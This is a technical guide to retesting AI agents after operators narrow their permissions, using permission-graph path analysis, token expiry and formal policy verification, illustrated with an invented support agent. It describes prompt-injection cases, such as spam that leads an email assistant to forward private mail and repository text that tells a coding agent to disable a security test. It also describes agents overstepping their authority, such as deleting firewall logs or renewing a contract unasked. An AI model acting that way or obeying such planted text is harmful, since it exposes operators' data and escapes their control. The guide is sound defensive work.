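# Retesting AI agents after their permissions are narrowed, and reporting the risk that remains

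## Paths, permissions and what narrowing changes

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent as a language model that works for a user by calling software tools in a loop. If a user asks an agent to summarize what recent emails report about an event and save the result, the agent searches the mailbox, opens some messages and writes a file. The model chooses each step based on what the previous one returned. An agent can change a record or send a message by mistake, while a chatbot's mistakes mostly stay on the screen until a person acts on them.

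When an operator (the organisation that runs an agent) learns that the agent could do harm with the access it has, it usually keeps the agent but narrows its access. Narrowing means removing a permission, limiting its scope or duration, or requiring a person to approve its use. It can fail to prevent the harm if another route leads to the same result, an old credential still works, or a later update restores the access. A retest checks whether the harm is still possible in the current configuration. Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for the controls in place.

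### How an agent comes to act

The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into tool calls, such as database queries or shell commands. A shell is a text interface through which a program can run other programs on the machine. The service that receives the call checks a credential, such as a key or token that identifies the caller, and carries out the request if the credential allows it.

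An agent can have valid credentials for an action that nobody asked it to take. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The company may well permit payments of that size to that vendor. But renewing the subscription would also commit the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do, and checks on the vendor and the amount would not catch this.

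Prompt injection makes this worse. An attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, such as an email or a shared document, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls this "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs" (large language models). Christodorescu and colleagues explain that the problem is hard partly because agents have to take some direction from what they read. A tool's documentation is useless unless it changes how the agent uses the tool, so a filter cannot remove every instruction. Training a model to refuse helps, but the guarantee is only statistical, because a model that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time still allows it 1% of the time.

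Adding a line such as "never email customer data" to the agent's instructions may well make the harm rarer, but it does not count as narrowing the agent's permissions. The limit has to be somewhere the model's output cannot change it, such as the database's permission check or the network's rules.

### Why harm usually takes a combination

A path is a chain of steps from something that can influence an agent, through access the agent holds, to a harmful effect. Meta gives the example of an email assistant that reads a spam message containing hidden instructions, then gathers private messages from the user's inbox and forwards them to the attacker. The leak requires the assistant to read the spam, read the inbox and send mail. Reading spam is harmless by itself, and the user wants the assistant to do the other two.

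Meta's rule is therefore that, within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data or systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under human supervision or some other reliable check. In the example, the operator can choose which property to restrict. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without private data, or send mail to untrusted recipients only after a person has checked the draft.

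Reviewing permissions one at a time will miss such chains. Microsoft's security guidance of July 2026 describes an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk, but together they let the agent do things that no one authorised as a whole. Such access often builds up slowly. A team gives an agent a read-only role, the work grows to include fixing what the agent finds, and the team grants write access without rethinking the role. OpenAI wants operators to review capabilities in combination as well as singly. It says that access to sensitive data combined with the ability to send data externally creates a disclosure path, and that a shell with unrestricted network access can bypass higher-level controls.

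Some harms require only an overly broad permission and a one-sentence request, with no hidden instructions from an outsider. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from five countries wrote together, describes an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to company devices. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. Meta notes that its rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

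The single-session limit leaves another gap when an agent keeps a memory. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes an illustrative scenario in which a dormant rule sits in shared memory until a later email triggers it. Deleting the email does not remove the rule. Matsuoka has found no public record of an attack that ran through the whole scenario, so it is better evidence about how to reason than about what attackers do. The same reasoning applies to much simpler agents. The questions after blocking one step are which alternative paths remain and which controls lie on every path. Path analysis is the way to answer them. It means listing the paths that an agent's permissions, identities, tools and inputs make possible, which software can do by searching a map of the permissions.

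### Three measures of reach and harm

OpenAI defines three terms that help compare an agent before and after a change. The reachable surface is everything the agent's access makes possible, including which systems and data it can open, what it can do with them and where it can send information. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible after the enforced controls have acted. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before it needs another independent decision.

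The guide applies the vocabulary to an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. This agent may be able to read sensitive records and prepare a message to someone outside the company, so its reachable surface is broad. Suppose the operator requires independent approval before any reply goes out. This limits what the agent can send, but it does not undo the sensitive read or prevent disclosure through another permitted path. OpenAI advises limiting both the data access and the outbound effects.

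The approval requirement affects the three measures differently. If email was the agent's only external channel, the maximum completed effect has dropped from a sent message to a draft. The agent can still read as many records as before. How much the effective blast radius has shrunk depends on how often the approver refuses a bad message, which can't be determined from a configuration file. An operator who reports only that "external sending now requires approval" leaves out most of this.

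The same guide separates an attempted action from a completed impact. In its example, text in a code repository instructs a coding agent to install an unapproved software component and disable a security test. The agent may try, but repository policies should refuse the change before it reaches production. A tester who watches only the model would call this a failure, while one who looks only at production would not learn that the agent still follows hidden instructions. A retest should record both the agent's attempt and the policies' refusal, because the next path may have no such control.

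### Four kinds of narrowing

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, uses the term "excessive agency" for the damage that comes from giving a model more power than its task needs. Excessive agency ranks third on OWASP's 2026 list and prompt injection ranks first, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces the problem to excessive functionality, excessive permissions or excessive autonomy. An older edition, OWASP's *LLM08*, gives a remedy for each cause, using the example of a mailbox assistant that a malicious email could trick into sending spam. The operator could limit functionality by installing a plugin that only reads mail, limit permissions by connecting to the mail service with read-only rights, or limit autonomy by making the user review every draft and press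 "send". These three categories leave out how long access lasts, which needs separate treatment because the Australian Signals Directorate advises operators to limit access to the exact resources, operations and timeframes that the work requires.

Taking away a tool removes its step from every path that used it, whether that step was reading data partway through or sending it out at the end. But the agent may be able to perform the same step with another tool. An agent without a mail tool may still be able to send data if it has a shell and an open network connection. Taking a tool off the agent's list also does not by itself revoke the credential behind it, which another component may still hold.

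Limiting scope leaves the step in place but reduces what it can reach. Microsoft recommends setting limits by resource (which workspace or site), data (which collection or sensitivity label) and operation (read, write, export or administer). A scope limit can apply anywhere on a path. A list of trusted senders limits the input, a restriction to certain records limits what the agent can read, and a list of permitted recipients limits where it can send data. Anything within the limit remains possible, so a retest has to check exactly where the limit lies. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that incomplete or outdated allow lists (lists of what an agent may use) can give agents more access than the operator intended.

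Shortening the duration changes when a step is possible. The agent receives a credential for one piece of work and loses it afterwards, so the step fails outside that window. An attack through a malicious ticket still works if the agent reads the ticket while it holds the credential. The limit also depends on access actually ending. Microsoft observes that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice, and OpenAI points out that tokens already in circulation can stay valid after the operator stops issuing new ones. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes a similar scenario, in which an attacker compromises a component of an agent that sorts customer-support tickets. Because the agent keeps relying on stored authorisation decisions, it can call sensitive account functions that should have required a fresh check each time.

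An approval gate makes an agent's action wait until a person allows or refuses it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends gates for actions where errors would have serious consequences, such as resetting systems, sending outbound network traffic or deleting critical records. The steps before the gate run as they did before it was added. The path from the agent's request to the effect is still complete, but it now includes a human decision, and Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly.

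Some changes prevent an effect and others only make it smaller. OWASP's older entry draws this line when it treats a cap on the rate of outgoing mail as a way to reduce the damage, separate from the three remedies that avoid it. Three terms keep the outcomes apart:

- A path is blocked when a control outside the model prevents a necessary step and a retest on the present configuration has shown it.
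- A path is reduced when someone can still complete it, but less often, with less effect, or only after approval.
- A path is pending retest when the operator has changed it but has no valid evidence yet for the configuration now in force.

These working definitions don't come from a standard. They describe both a path and the evidence about it, so running a test can change a path from "pending retest" to "blocked" even if the permission setting stays the same.

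### An invented support agent with twelve paths

A hypothetical company runs a customer-support agent. The agent reads support tickets and shared documents, either of which an attacker might influence. It can open two sensitive sources, the customer records and a shared drive, and it can send data out through an external chat tool, email, or a shell with network access. A disclosure path combines one type of text, one sensitive source and one way to send data out, so there are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 paths. One path runs from a ticket through the customer records to email.

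The multiplication also gives the number of paths that each cut would affect. Each exit lies on 2 × 2 = 4 of the twelve paths, while each input or sensitive source lies on 2 × 3 = 6. Cutting off tickets would therefore remove half of the paths, but a support agent cannot do its job without reading tickets. The operator leaves the inputs and sources alone and changes only the exits.

| Way out | Paths through it | What the operator did | Kind of narrowing |
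|---|---|---|---|
| External chat | 4 | Removed the tool | Removal |
| Email | 4 | Put an approval gate on sending | Approval |
| Shell with network access | 4 | Restricted the network access yesterday | Scope |

After these changes the agent can still read everything it could read before, and hidden instructions can still reach it. It just has fewer ways to send anything out. The effects of restricting chat, email and the shell also depend on one another. Until yesterday, an attacker who found no chat tool and could not get a message past the approver might have tried the shell, so the changes to chat and email may have done little to reduce the total risk while the shell's connection stayed open. Much now depends on the shell restriction, which is the newest and the one the operator has had the least time to test.

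The count of twelve includes only disclosure paths that use the access on this list. An agent with a shell may also be able to alter or delete files. If the agent can write to a document that outsiders read, that document is a fourth way out, and the count rises to sixteen. The paths also differ in how likely and how harmful they are. For example, any customer can file a ticket, but planting text in a shared document will often require an account. A retest is needed before any of the twelve paths can be called blocked, because the operator's record of the three changes is not enough evidence.

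## Re-running the path analysis on a map of permissions

The operator can check the three changes without running the agent. Software builds maps of the permissions before and after the changes, lists the paths on each, and compares the lists. The check puts no hidden instructions into a live system, and it covers every route on the map, including ones a human tester would not think of. But a map can omit permissions or be out of date, and the comparison does not reveal either fault.

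### How the search works

The map is a directed graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). The method has six steps:

1. Collect the agent's identities, tools and credentials, the inputs it reads, and the data and destinations it can reach. Each of these is a node.
2. Draw an edge from one node to another when control of the first gives control of the second or access to it. A support ticket gets an edge to the agent because text in the ticket can influence what the agent does.
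3. Mark the untrusted inputs as starting points and the harmful effects as end points. Search for every route between them and save the list.
4. Make the change.
5. Collect the data again from the live systems and rebuild the map.
6. Search again, and sort the routes into those that have gone, those that remain and those that are new.

The second map in step 5 has to come from the systems that enforce the permissions. An operator may be tempted to skip this step and edit the old map instead, deleting the edge for any permission they believe is gone. The search would then find no paths through that permission, even if the agent still has it.

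A common method is breadth-first search, which starts at one node, visits every node one edge away, then every node two edges away, and continues until it finds no new nodes. The search can also run backwards from the harm. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026), a study of agents that load packaged instructions called skills, lists the sensitive operations in each agent's code and traces back through the functions that call them. This produced 1,566 candidate paths across 11 agents. A search that only checks whether a harmful effect is reachable can stop at the first route it finds, but a before-and-after comparison needs every route, because a change often removes one and leaves another.

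Collecting the data is usually harder than searching it, because access is granted in many places. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) lists four of them in Microsoft Entra, the directory service many companies use to manage accounts. An agent's identity can belong to groups, hold directory roles, receive permissions that users delegate to it, and receive permissions as an application. A collector that reads only some of these will produce a map with missing edges.

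Some permissions also let an agent reach others. Microsoft does not let an agent identity hold the most powerful directory roles, such as Global Administrator, but it does allow the Windows 365 Administrator role, which Compass Security points out can manage security groups. The map therefore needs edges from that role to the groups it can manage, and from those groups to whatever they give access to. Compass Security also found that Microsoft's official list of roles an agent can hold omitted one, so a map based on that list would have omitted it too.

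### The support agent before and after the changes

The first map of the support agent has nine nodes: two inputs, the agent, two sensitive sources, three exits and the world outside the company. Two edges run from the inputs to the agent, two from the agent to the sources, six from the sources to the exits, and three from the exits to the outside. The search finds the same twelve paths counted earlier.

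Each of the six edges in the middle comes from two permissions held by the same agent, not from a single setting. The edge from customer records to email, for example, exists because one agent can both read the records and send mail. Whoever builds the map has to add a rule that draws an edge for every such pair. Without that rule, the map would contain only ordinary permissions and the search would find no disclosure path.

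After the changes, the operator collects the data again and gets a second list.

| Way out | Paths before | Paths after | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| External chat | 4 | 0 | The agent no longer has the tool |
| Email | 4 | 4 | The edge remains, with an approval on it |
| Shell with network access | 4 | 4 or 0 | Depends on whether the collector has read the new network rule, and on what the rule allows |

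The email paths stay on the map because a person can still let a bad message through. The map needs to record the approval step, or the gated edge will look the same as an open one. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing tool that attaches each safeguard, with its mechanism and rule, to the component it protects. The tool keeps the path as a candidate and treats the safeguard as a condition that an attack would have to satisfy or get around. For the support agent, the map can show that all four email paths go through approval, but not how often reviewers refuse a bad message.

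The four shell paths are harder to interpret. If the collector last read the network settings two days ago, the map still shows the old open connection, and the paths will appear even if yesterday's restriction works perfectly. A fresh collection fixes this, and the result then depends on the rule. If the rule blocks every outside destination, the paths disappear. If it still allows one site where outsiders can read what the agent posts, all four paths remain and only the last edge is narrower. If the collector does not read network rules at all, the paths will stay on the map indefinitely, however well the rule works.

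### A forgotten edge

Now suppose the agent can also start a reporting workflow and write text into its reports. The workflow runs under its own service account, which can post to the same external chat. The collector read only the agent's own identity, so neither map included the workflow.

Adding the workflow to the map creates a fourth way out. Each of the two inputs can lead through either of the two sources to the workflow, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 paths through it to external chat return. These paths existed before the chat tool was removed. A complete first map would have listed sixteen paths, eight of them ending in chat, and removing the chat tool would have cut those eight to four. The operator's comparison showed a fall from four to zero because it omitted the workflow.

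Searching backwards from the external channel is a good way to find such an edge. The chat service keeps its own list of accounts that may post to the channel, and the reporting account is on it regardless of what the agent's configuration shows. For each account on the list, the operator can then check whether the agent can start it, instruct it or supply it with text.

### How SpecterOps maps agents on Microsoft's platforms

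The problem of the second identity is common enough that a commercial product, SpecterOps's BloodHound Enterprise, now models it. The product maps how an attacker could move between accounts and resources in a company's directory and cloud services. *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026) describes an extension for agents that SpecterOps announced in July 2026.

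The extension's main addition concerns agents that act as somebody else. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, the person who builds an agent (the maker) can connect it to another service with their own credentials. Microsoft confirms that the agent then signs in to that service as the maker, no matter who is using the agent. Administrators have a setting to control this. The extension records the relationship with an edge called AZAgent_ActsAs, which runs from the agent to the identity it uses.

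Shamir's example has three edges: a junior employee is allowed to use the agent, the agent acts under its maker's identity, and the maker can open sensitive resources in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The employee can therefore reach the resources through the agent, but a review of the employee's own permissions would not show this because the employee has no direct rights to them.

Removing the employee's own access to the resources would not close the route, because the route doesn't use that access. To close it, the operator has to cut one of the three edges by stopping the employee from using the agent, making the agent sign in with each user's own credentials, or reducing what the maker can open.

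Other combinations shorten the route or open it to more people. If the agent requires no sign-in, anyone with the link can start at the first edge. Someone with permission to edit the agent can change its instructions while it continues to act as the maker. An agent can also hand work to a flow in Power Automate, Microsoft's workflow tool, and that flow can start another flow with its own connections. By then, the decision about access may not involve the original user. The invented reporting workflow has the same structure.

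The extension draws the AZAgent_ActsAs edge only after confirming that the agent is not using the permissions of the user who called it. Shamir also acknowledges that it does not currently draw edges for connection sharing, for the access that a connection gives to an identity, or for people who may run a flow but not edit it. It also omits several relationships in Azure AI Foundry, another Microsoft platform for building agents, and the links between Foundry agents. These gaps exist because Microsoft's interfaces do not expose all of this information cleanly, and SpecterOps would rather omit an edge than infer it.

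That policy makes sense for a security team deciding what to fix first, because false paths waste the team's time. It is less suited to a retest, where the operator wants to know that no paths remain. A map like this could show the reporting workflow and its connection but omit the account behind them, which would hide the four chat paths. SpecterOps' *Bring attack path visibility to AWS and Agentic AI* (2026) offered agent identity mapping as a beta, in which customers would help refine data collection and validate findings. Shamir gives no figure for how many real paths the extension misses, so an operator cannot yet quantify the gap.

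### What "no path found" can mean

A search that finds no path rules out only routes made entirely of edges on the map. Let M be the set of edges on the map and R the set of edges that exist in reality. Adding edges to a graph can create routes but never removes any, so if M contains all of R, even with some false edges, finding no route in M proves that there is none in R. If M lacks an edge of R, the search shows nothing about routes that use that edge. A finding of "no path" is therefore strongest when the map errs towards including too many edges.

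A path the search finds is real only if every edge on it is real, so a map that includes too much will produce many paths that nobody could complete. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026), which presents a tool for analysing agents' code, accounts for this by treating a sensitive operation as a starting point for analysis rather than a confirmed vulnerability. An attacker's text may influence the operation directly, other code may prevent the text from reaching it, or a check may constrain the operation.

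Lv and colleagues' tool derived 70 candidate paths across five widely used open-source coding agents. When the researchers ran the agents with the agents' normal safeguards in place, 44 of the 70 paths (62.86%) ended in a security violation. The other 26 may have been impossible, or the test conversation may not have steered the agent to the right step. A path that remains on the support agent's map after a change is therefore a good candidate for testing, but the operator should not yet describe it as a working attack.

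Missed paths are harder to count because nobody has the full list, but comparing tools gives a rough idea. On Langflow, a platform for building agents, Lv and colleagues' tool found 11 confirmed vulnerabilities, while one earlier tool found three and another found none. Lv and colleagues ran the comparison themselves on a single program, and all three tools look for flaws in code, whereas the support agent's map records grants of access. The numbers won't carry over to the map, but the comparison shows that a tool can return an empty list when vulnerabilities exist.

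An operator can make a negative result more convincing by stating which kinds of edge the map includes and by adding doubtful edges for the retest. If the four chat paths are still absent after the operator draws an edge for every account that might post to the channel, the result is stronger evidence that they are gone. For a single permission policy, a separate method can sometimes prove a limit that holds for all possible requests.

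### Access that outlives the change

A map shows what the systems would grant now, but an agent may still hold a token issued before its permissions were narrowed. If the token lists the agent's groups and roles, removing the agent from a group has no effect until it gets a new token.

Microsoft's *Managed identity best practice recommendations* describes a delay that matters for agents. A managed identity is an account that Azure attaches to software so that developers don't have to handle passwords. Azure caches the identity's tokens for around 24 hours, and administrators can't force an early refresh, so removing the identity from a group may not take effect for several hours. Microsoft repeats the warning in its instructions for giving managed identities application roles. If the delay is unacceptable, it recommends attaching permissions directly to the identity instead of through a group.

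Amazon's cloud service, by contrast, looks up a temporary credential's permissions each time someone uses it, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. The credential can stay valid for up to 36 hours, but once the operator removes all its permissions, requests that use it start to fail, usually after a few minutes. How long an operator should wait before retesting depends on which of these designs a service uses.

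| What the agent may still hold | How long it can last | What can end it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| A user's access token from Entra | 1 hour by default | Near-immediate revocation, in applications that support it |
| A session that an application issued itself | Until it expires | Only the application can revoke it |
| A managed identity's group or role, held in a cached token | Around 24 hours | No forced refresh is available |
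| A temporary AWS credential | 15 minutes to 36 hours | Removing the permissions behind it |

The first two rows come from Microsoft's instructions for revoking a user's access, for example after a dismissal. They apply to an agent that uses a person's sign-in, such as its maker's. Entra can stop issuing new tokens, but it cannot directly cancel a session that another application started, and that application might not check with Entra again until the session ends.

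A temporary block can also mislead a tester. AWS tells administrators who cut off a user with a deny policy to leave the policy in place for at least 12 hours. If they remove it earlier, any session that is still active regains its access. A tester who retested during those hours would find the path closed, but the path would reopen if someone removed the policy too early.

OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its authority as separate operations, because ending a task may not cancel a token that another service already holds, and revoking a credential does not halt work already in progress. For example, if the operator stops the support agent at noon, the reporting workflow that the agent started at eleven can continue under its own account and post to the chat that evening. The operator has to stop the workflow and revoke its access, then check that both have happened.

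### Group grants and shared accounts

Some of the access that remains after permissions are narrowed never expires. If an agent received access to the customer records both directly and through a group, removing the direct grant leaves the group's grant in place. In Entra, an agent can also get access from its blueprint, a parent object that can own many agents. According to Semperis, a directory-security company, the data model now records the permissions an agent inherits from its blueprint, and Entra applies them when it issues the agent's token. An operator could therefore delete every grant on the agent itself, and the next token would still carry the inherited permissions. Semperis describes the fields that record these permissions as recent additions to a beta version, so a collector written before they were added probably doesn't read them.

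Changing the blueprint would fix that, but it may affect every other agent under it. Shared accounts have the same problem. A company can attach one managed identity to several machines, and Microsoft notes that anyone who can run code on one of those machines has all the access of the identities attached to it. In its example, a user called Alice has no rights to a storage account, but she can read and change the data because she can run code in an application that has those rights. An agent with a shell can gain access the same way, so the support agent's map needs an edge from the shell to every identity attached to its machine, including any that administrators attached for another purpose.

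Shared accounts also make a before-and-after comparison harder to interpret. If the reporting account also serves the finance team, the operator may be reluctant to remove the account's chat access and may instead stop the agent from starting the workflow. That blocks the agent's route, but the account can still post, so the four paths will return if anyone later connects the agent to another job that uses the account.

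### Why the result needs a date

The lists update with a delay. Microsoft Defender for Cloud, a security product that looks for attack paths in a company's cloud accounts, now includes agents in its maps. In January 2026 Microsoft showed a path from an internet-facing interface, through an agent, to a store of sensitive data. Microsoft's *Identify and remediate attack paths* says that a path can stay on the list for up to 24 hours after someone resolves it. If Defender had listed the support agent's four shell paths, they could still be there today, one day after the restriction, even if the restriction had worked.

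BloodHound Enterprise can keep old data for longer. According to SpecterOps' *Data retention*, the product removes a grant from its map when the next collection finds that the grant is gone. If a collection fails to see a grant, perhaps because it covered a different part of the company, the product keeps the old entry for seven days by default. This prevents a failed scan from making a path look closed, but an edge on today's map may be based on last week's data. The operator should therefore check the "last seen" time on each item.

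The two kinds of delay lead to opposite mistakes. A list that is slow to update shows a closed path as open, which wastes some of the operator's time. An old token keeps a path open after a fresh map has dropped it, which is more dangerous because the operator may stop looking. To avoid both mistakes, the operator should wait until the old tokens have expired and then collect the permissions again.

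Paths can also disappear from a list when the agent hasn't changed. In July 2025 Microsoft described Defender's list as showing potential paths that could lead to a breach. Microsoft now says the list covers only threats that begin outside the organisation, and warns that it may therefore be empty. A path that starts with an employee's request to an agent could have dropped off the list since then. Microsoft also says that people with limited permissions may not see a path's full details, so two colleagues could compare the same list and disagree. In BloodHound Enterprise, users can hide a finding by marking it as accepted.

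New paths are just as ambiguous, because a product update can reveal a path that had existed for years. SpecterOps' *Release notes* (2026) record regular additions to the map. In March 2026 the product began to collect a type of Azure trust relationship that it had not modelled before, and an October release added more detail about access to code on GitHub. The notes also warn that a coming change could create duplicate nodes or mismatched identities for customers with older collectors. One path would then look like two, or an old path would seem to vanish while a new one appears. It is safest to use the same collector version, account and settings for both maps.

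A useful result therefore includes the date of collection, the version of the tool, the account that ran it and the kinds of edge on the map. For the support agent's shell, today's entry might read: "Four paths shown. Network rules last collected before the restriction." The next reader would then know to collect the rules again, and the four paths are pending retest until somebody does.

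## Proving that a new policy allows less than the old one

A search of a permission map covers only the routes on the map. If the operator has the text of a permission policy, software can prove a limit that holds for every request the policy could allow, including requests nobody has thought to test.

### Containment and denial

A permission policy is a set of rules that allow or refuse requests. A request specifies who is acting, the action, and the resource it affects. Let S(old) be the set of requests the old policy allows, and S(new) the set the new one allows. The change is a narrowing when S(new) ⊆ S(old), which means the new policy allows nothing the old one refused. *Progent* (2025), which describes a system for controlling agents' tool calls, uses this definition with tool calls as the requests. In its example, restricting Slack messages to one recipient narrows a policy, and adding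 tools expands it.

Every set is a subset of itself, so a change that removes nothing also counts as a narrowing. An operator who wants to close a path must therefore also prove that the new policy blocks a step on it. Suppose the step is the support agent reading a file on the shared drive, and let H be the set of requests that would perform it. The new policy blocks the step when S(new) ∩ H is empty, where S(new) is the set of requests the policy allows.

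The containment check shows that the new policy allows nothing the old one didn't, and the denial check shows that it blocks the step the change was meant to remove. A policy can pass either check and fail the other. For example, if an operator removes drive access and adds a payment tool in the same edit, the new policy passes the denial check for the drive but fails the containment check because the payment tool is new.

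### How a solver looks for a counterexample

There is no limit on the possible file names and addresses, so nobody can try every request. Software translates the policies into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. For containment, the formula is "the new policy allows this request and the old policy refuses it". For denial, it is "the new policy allows this request and the request is in H".

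If the solver finds values that make the formula true, they form a counterexample, a specific request that disproves the claim. If it proves that no such values exist, there is no such request. If it runs out of time, the result is inconclusive.

*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) explains how this proof works for Cedar, an open-source language from AWS for writing permission rules. Cedar allows a request when at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does. Cedar's decision can depend on facts such as group membership, so the solver varies those facts along with the request. A counterexample therefore contains a request and the facts under which the policy allows it.

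A bug in the translation could make the tool report a proof when a counterexample exists. To rule this out, Torlak used Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. The proofs show that the analysis is sound (when it reports no counterexample, there is none) and complete (every counterexample it reports is real). Writing them exposed several subtle bugs. The proofs hold only if the solver, which Torlak did not verify, is correct. On eight example applications, the typical query took less than 40 milliseconds, so an operator could run the checks on every policy change.

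### Drive access that survives through a group

Suppose the invented company decides that its support agent no longer needs the shared drive. Cutting off the drive would break half of the disclosure paths. Two rules grant the access:

1. The support agent may read files on the shared drive.
2. Members of the group "support-tools" may read files on the shared drive.

The agent belongs to the group. The operator deletes rule 1 and runs the checks.

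| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Containment: does the new policy allow anything the old one refused? | No counterexample |
| Denial: can the support agent still read the shared drive? | Counterexample: the support agent reads a file on the drive as a member of support-tools |
| Denial, after the operator adds a rule forbidding the support agent to read the drive | No counterexample |

The new policy is narrower than the old one because it stops agents outside the group from reading the drive, which the old policy allowed. But this agent is in the group, so the change doesn't affect what it can read. An operator who ran only the containment check would correctly prove that the new policy is narrower, but would miss that the agent can still read the drive.

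The solver considers every possible group membership, so the operator has to compare the membership in the counterexample with the company's directory. Removing the agent from the group would stop the access today, but the denial check would return the same counterexample, because adding the agent back would restore the access. Adding the forbid rule gives a stronger result because in Cedar a forbid overrides every permit. The proof then holds whichever groups the agent joins later, and the other members keep their access.

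### What the AWS and Cedar tools return

AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess* documents a check for whether an updated policy grants any access that the existing one doesn't. It works on policies for IAM, the permission system of Amazon's cloud. The operator submits both policies, and the service returns PASS or FAIL with a message and a list of reasons. The reasons can identify the statement responsible, but the service doesn't return an example of a newly allowed request. In one of AWS's examples, the old policy lets people start and stop a virtual machine only if its owner tag matches their username. The new policy drops that condition, so the check returns FAIL.

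A PASS means that the updated policy allows no new access, while a FAIL means only that it "might allow new access". This fits Torlak's description of Zelkova, AWS's analyser for IAM policies, as sound but not complete. An operator can rely on a PASS but may need to investigate a FAIL that turns out to be harmless.

AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* lists two further checks. The denial check tests whether a policy withholds access that the operator specifies, and the other tests whether a policy can make a resource public. If an operator submits only the agent's own policy, the checks don't cover grants in other documents. For example, if a separate document granted the group its drive access, the agent's own policy would pass both the containment and denial checks.

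AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents a tool that classifies a change to a Cedar policy as equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable. "Incomparable" means that each policy allows something the other denies. In the worked example, a developer splits one rule for a photo-sharing site into three and expects no change in behaviour. The tool reports "less permissive" because a new rule against opening private files also stops owners from opening their own private photos.

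The source code of Cedar's command-line program, version 4.11.1, includes checks that print either "VERIFIED" or "DOES NOT HOLD" with a counterexample. To check that the new policy allows nothing the old one didn't, the operator supplies the new policy first and the old one second. In the opposite order, the program tests whether the new policy still allows everything the old one did, so an operator who mixes up the files could mistake a widening for a narrowing. To check that the new policy denies an unwanted step, the operator can write that step as a small policy and test whether it overlaps with the new one.

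Each run covers one type of user, one action and one type of resource, so a proof about "read" does not cover "export". The program also ignores policy templates, with a printed warning. Templates are rules with blanks that an application fills in for particular users or files. If the support-tools grant came from a template, the program could print "VERIFIED" even though the agent can still read the drive.

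AWS also uses Cedar to control agents directly. In its AgentCore service, a gateway checks each request against the policies before the agent reaches a tool. The operator chooses how strictly the service validates a new policy. The strict mode rejects any policy that the analysis finds overly permissive, overly restrictive or ineffective. The lenient mode skips that analysis and checks only that the policy fits the declared tools and data types. A policy's acceptance is therefore useful evidence only if the operator also records the mode.

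### Permissions that run out

The checks so far treat each request separately. But some permissions run out, such as permission to send one email per task. Whether a policy allows a request then depends on what the agent has already done, so the comparison has to cover sequences of requests.

*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) shows that comparing policies one request at a time can be badly misleading. For example, an agent's first permission lets it delete file B once, and its second lets it delete file A once. The system counts each deletion against the earliest permission on the list that covers it and has uses left. An operator then widens the first permission to cover either file.

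| Sequence | Before widening | After widening |
|---|---|---|
| Delete A, then B | Allowed | Refused |
| Delete B, then A | Allowed | Allowed |
| Delete A twice | Refused | Allowed |

After the change, deleting A uses up the first permission, and the second permission does not cover B. The wider policy now prevents a legitimate task and makes a forbidden one possible.

The reverse change matters more for a retest. Suppose the operator starts with the wider permission and narrows it to B alone. Every permission now covers the same files or fewer, yet the agent can delete A and then B, which the old policy blocked. If that sequence is harmful, the narrowing has given the agent a new way to cause harm, and checking requests one at a time will not reveal it.

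Agenra is a policy language with a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs. A call uses up its permission even if the tool then fails. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues separate two properties of a policy change. Safety means the new policy excludes the forbidden effects. Preservation means every sequence of calls that worked under the old policy still works.

The proof of preservation compares two ledgers, which are the old and new lists of permissions with a count of the uses of each. The software proposes a set of pairs, each matching a state of the old ledger with a state of the new one. Lean checks that the starting states form one of the pairs. It also checks that, from any pair, the new ledger allows every call the old one allows, and that recording the call in both ledgers leads to another pair in the set. Every old sequence of calls therefore still works, whatever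 its length. Raising a limit, adding a permission at the end of the list, or reordering permissions that never cover the same call always preserves old sequences, so these changes need no search. If the software finds no proof, the result is inconclusive.

Swapping the two ledgers in the same argument would prove narrowing, because it would show that the old policy already allowed every sequence the new one allows. This use follows from the definition, but the evaluation does not test it.

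A new policy can preserve every sequence of actions the old one allowed and still be unsafe. In the main example, an agent may send the public part of a private report to Alice once. Raising the limit on address lookups lets the agent check her address again, which does no harm. Raising the limit on sending also preserves every old sequence, but it allows a second email, which the task forbids.

Agenra looks for such violations by searching all sequences of events up to a chosen length, using a supplied list of possible tool results. It reports a policy as safe within that length only if the agent can also do something useful, since a policy that refuses everything would otherwise pass. A result for eight events does not rule out a violation at the ninth, and longer searches quickly become slow. For the report task, the search took 0.8 seconds to cover six events and 154 seconds to cover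 eight.

The main evaluation used 51 policy changes. The checks certified all 21 that preserved the old workflows and none of the 30 that broke one, taking roughly a tenth of a second each. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues wrote the 51 changes themselves and do not claim that the changes represent real maintenance. They also certified a real change, in which Dyad, an open-source app builder, raised its free message limit from five to ten. Dyad also refunds failed messages and resets the limit after a time, but Agenra's model omits both features.

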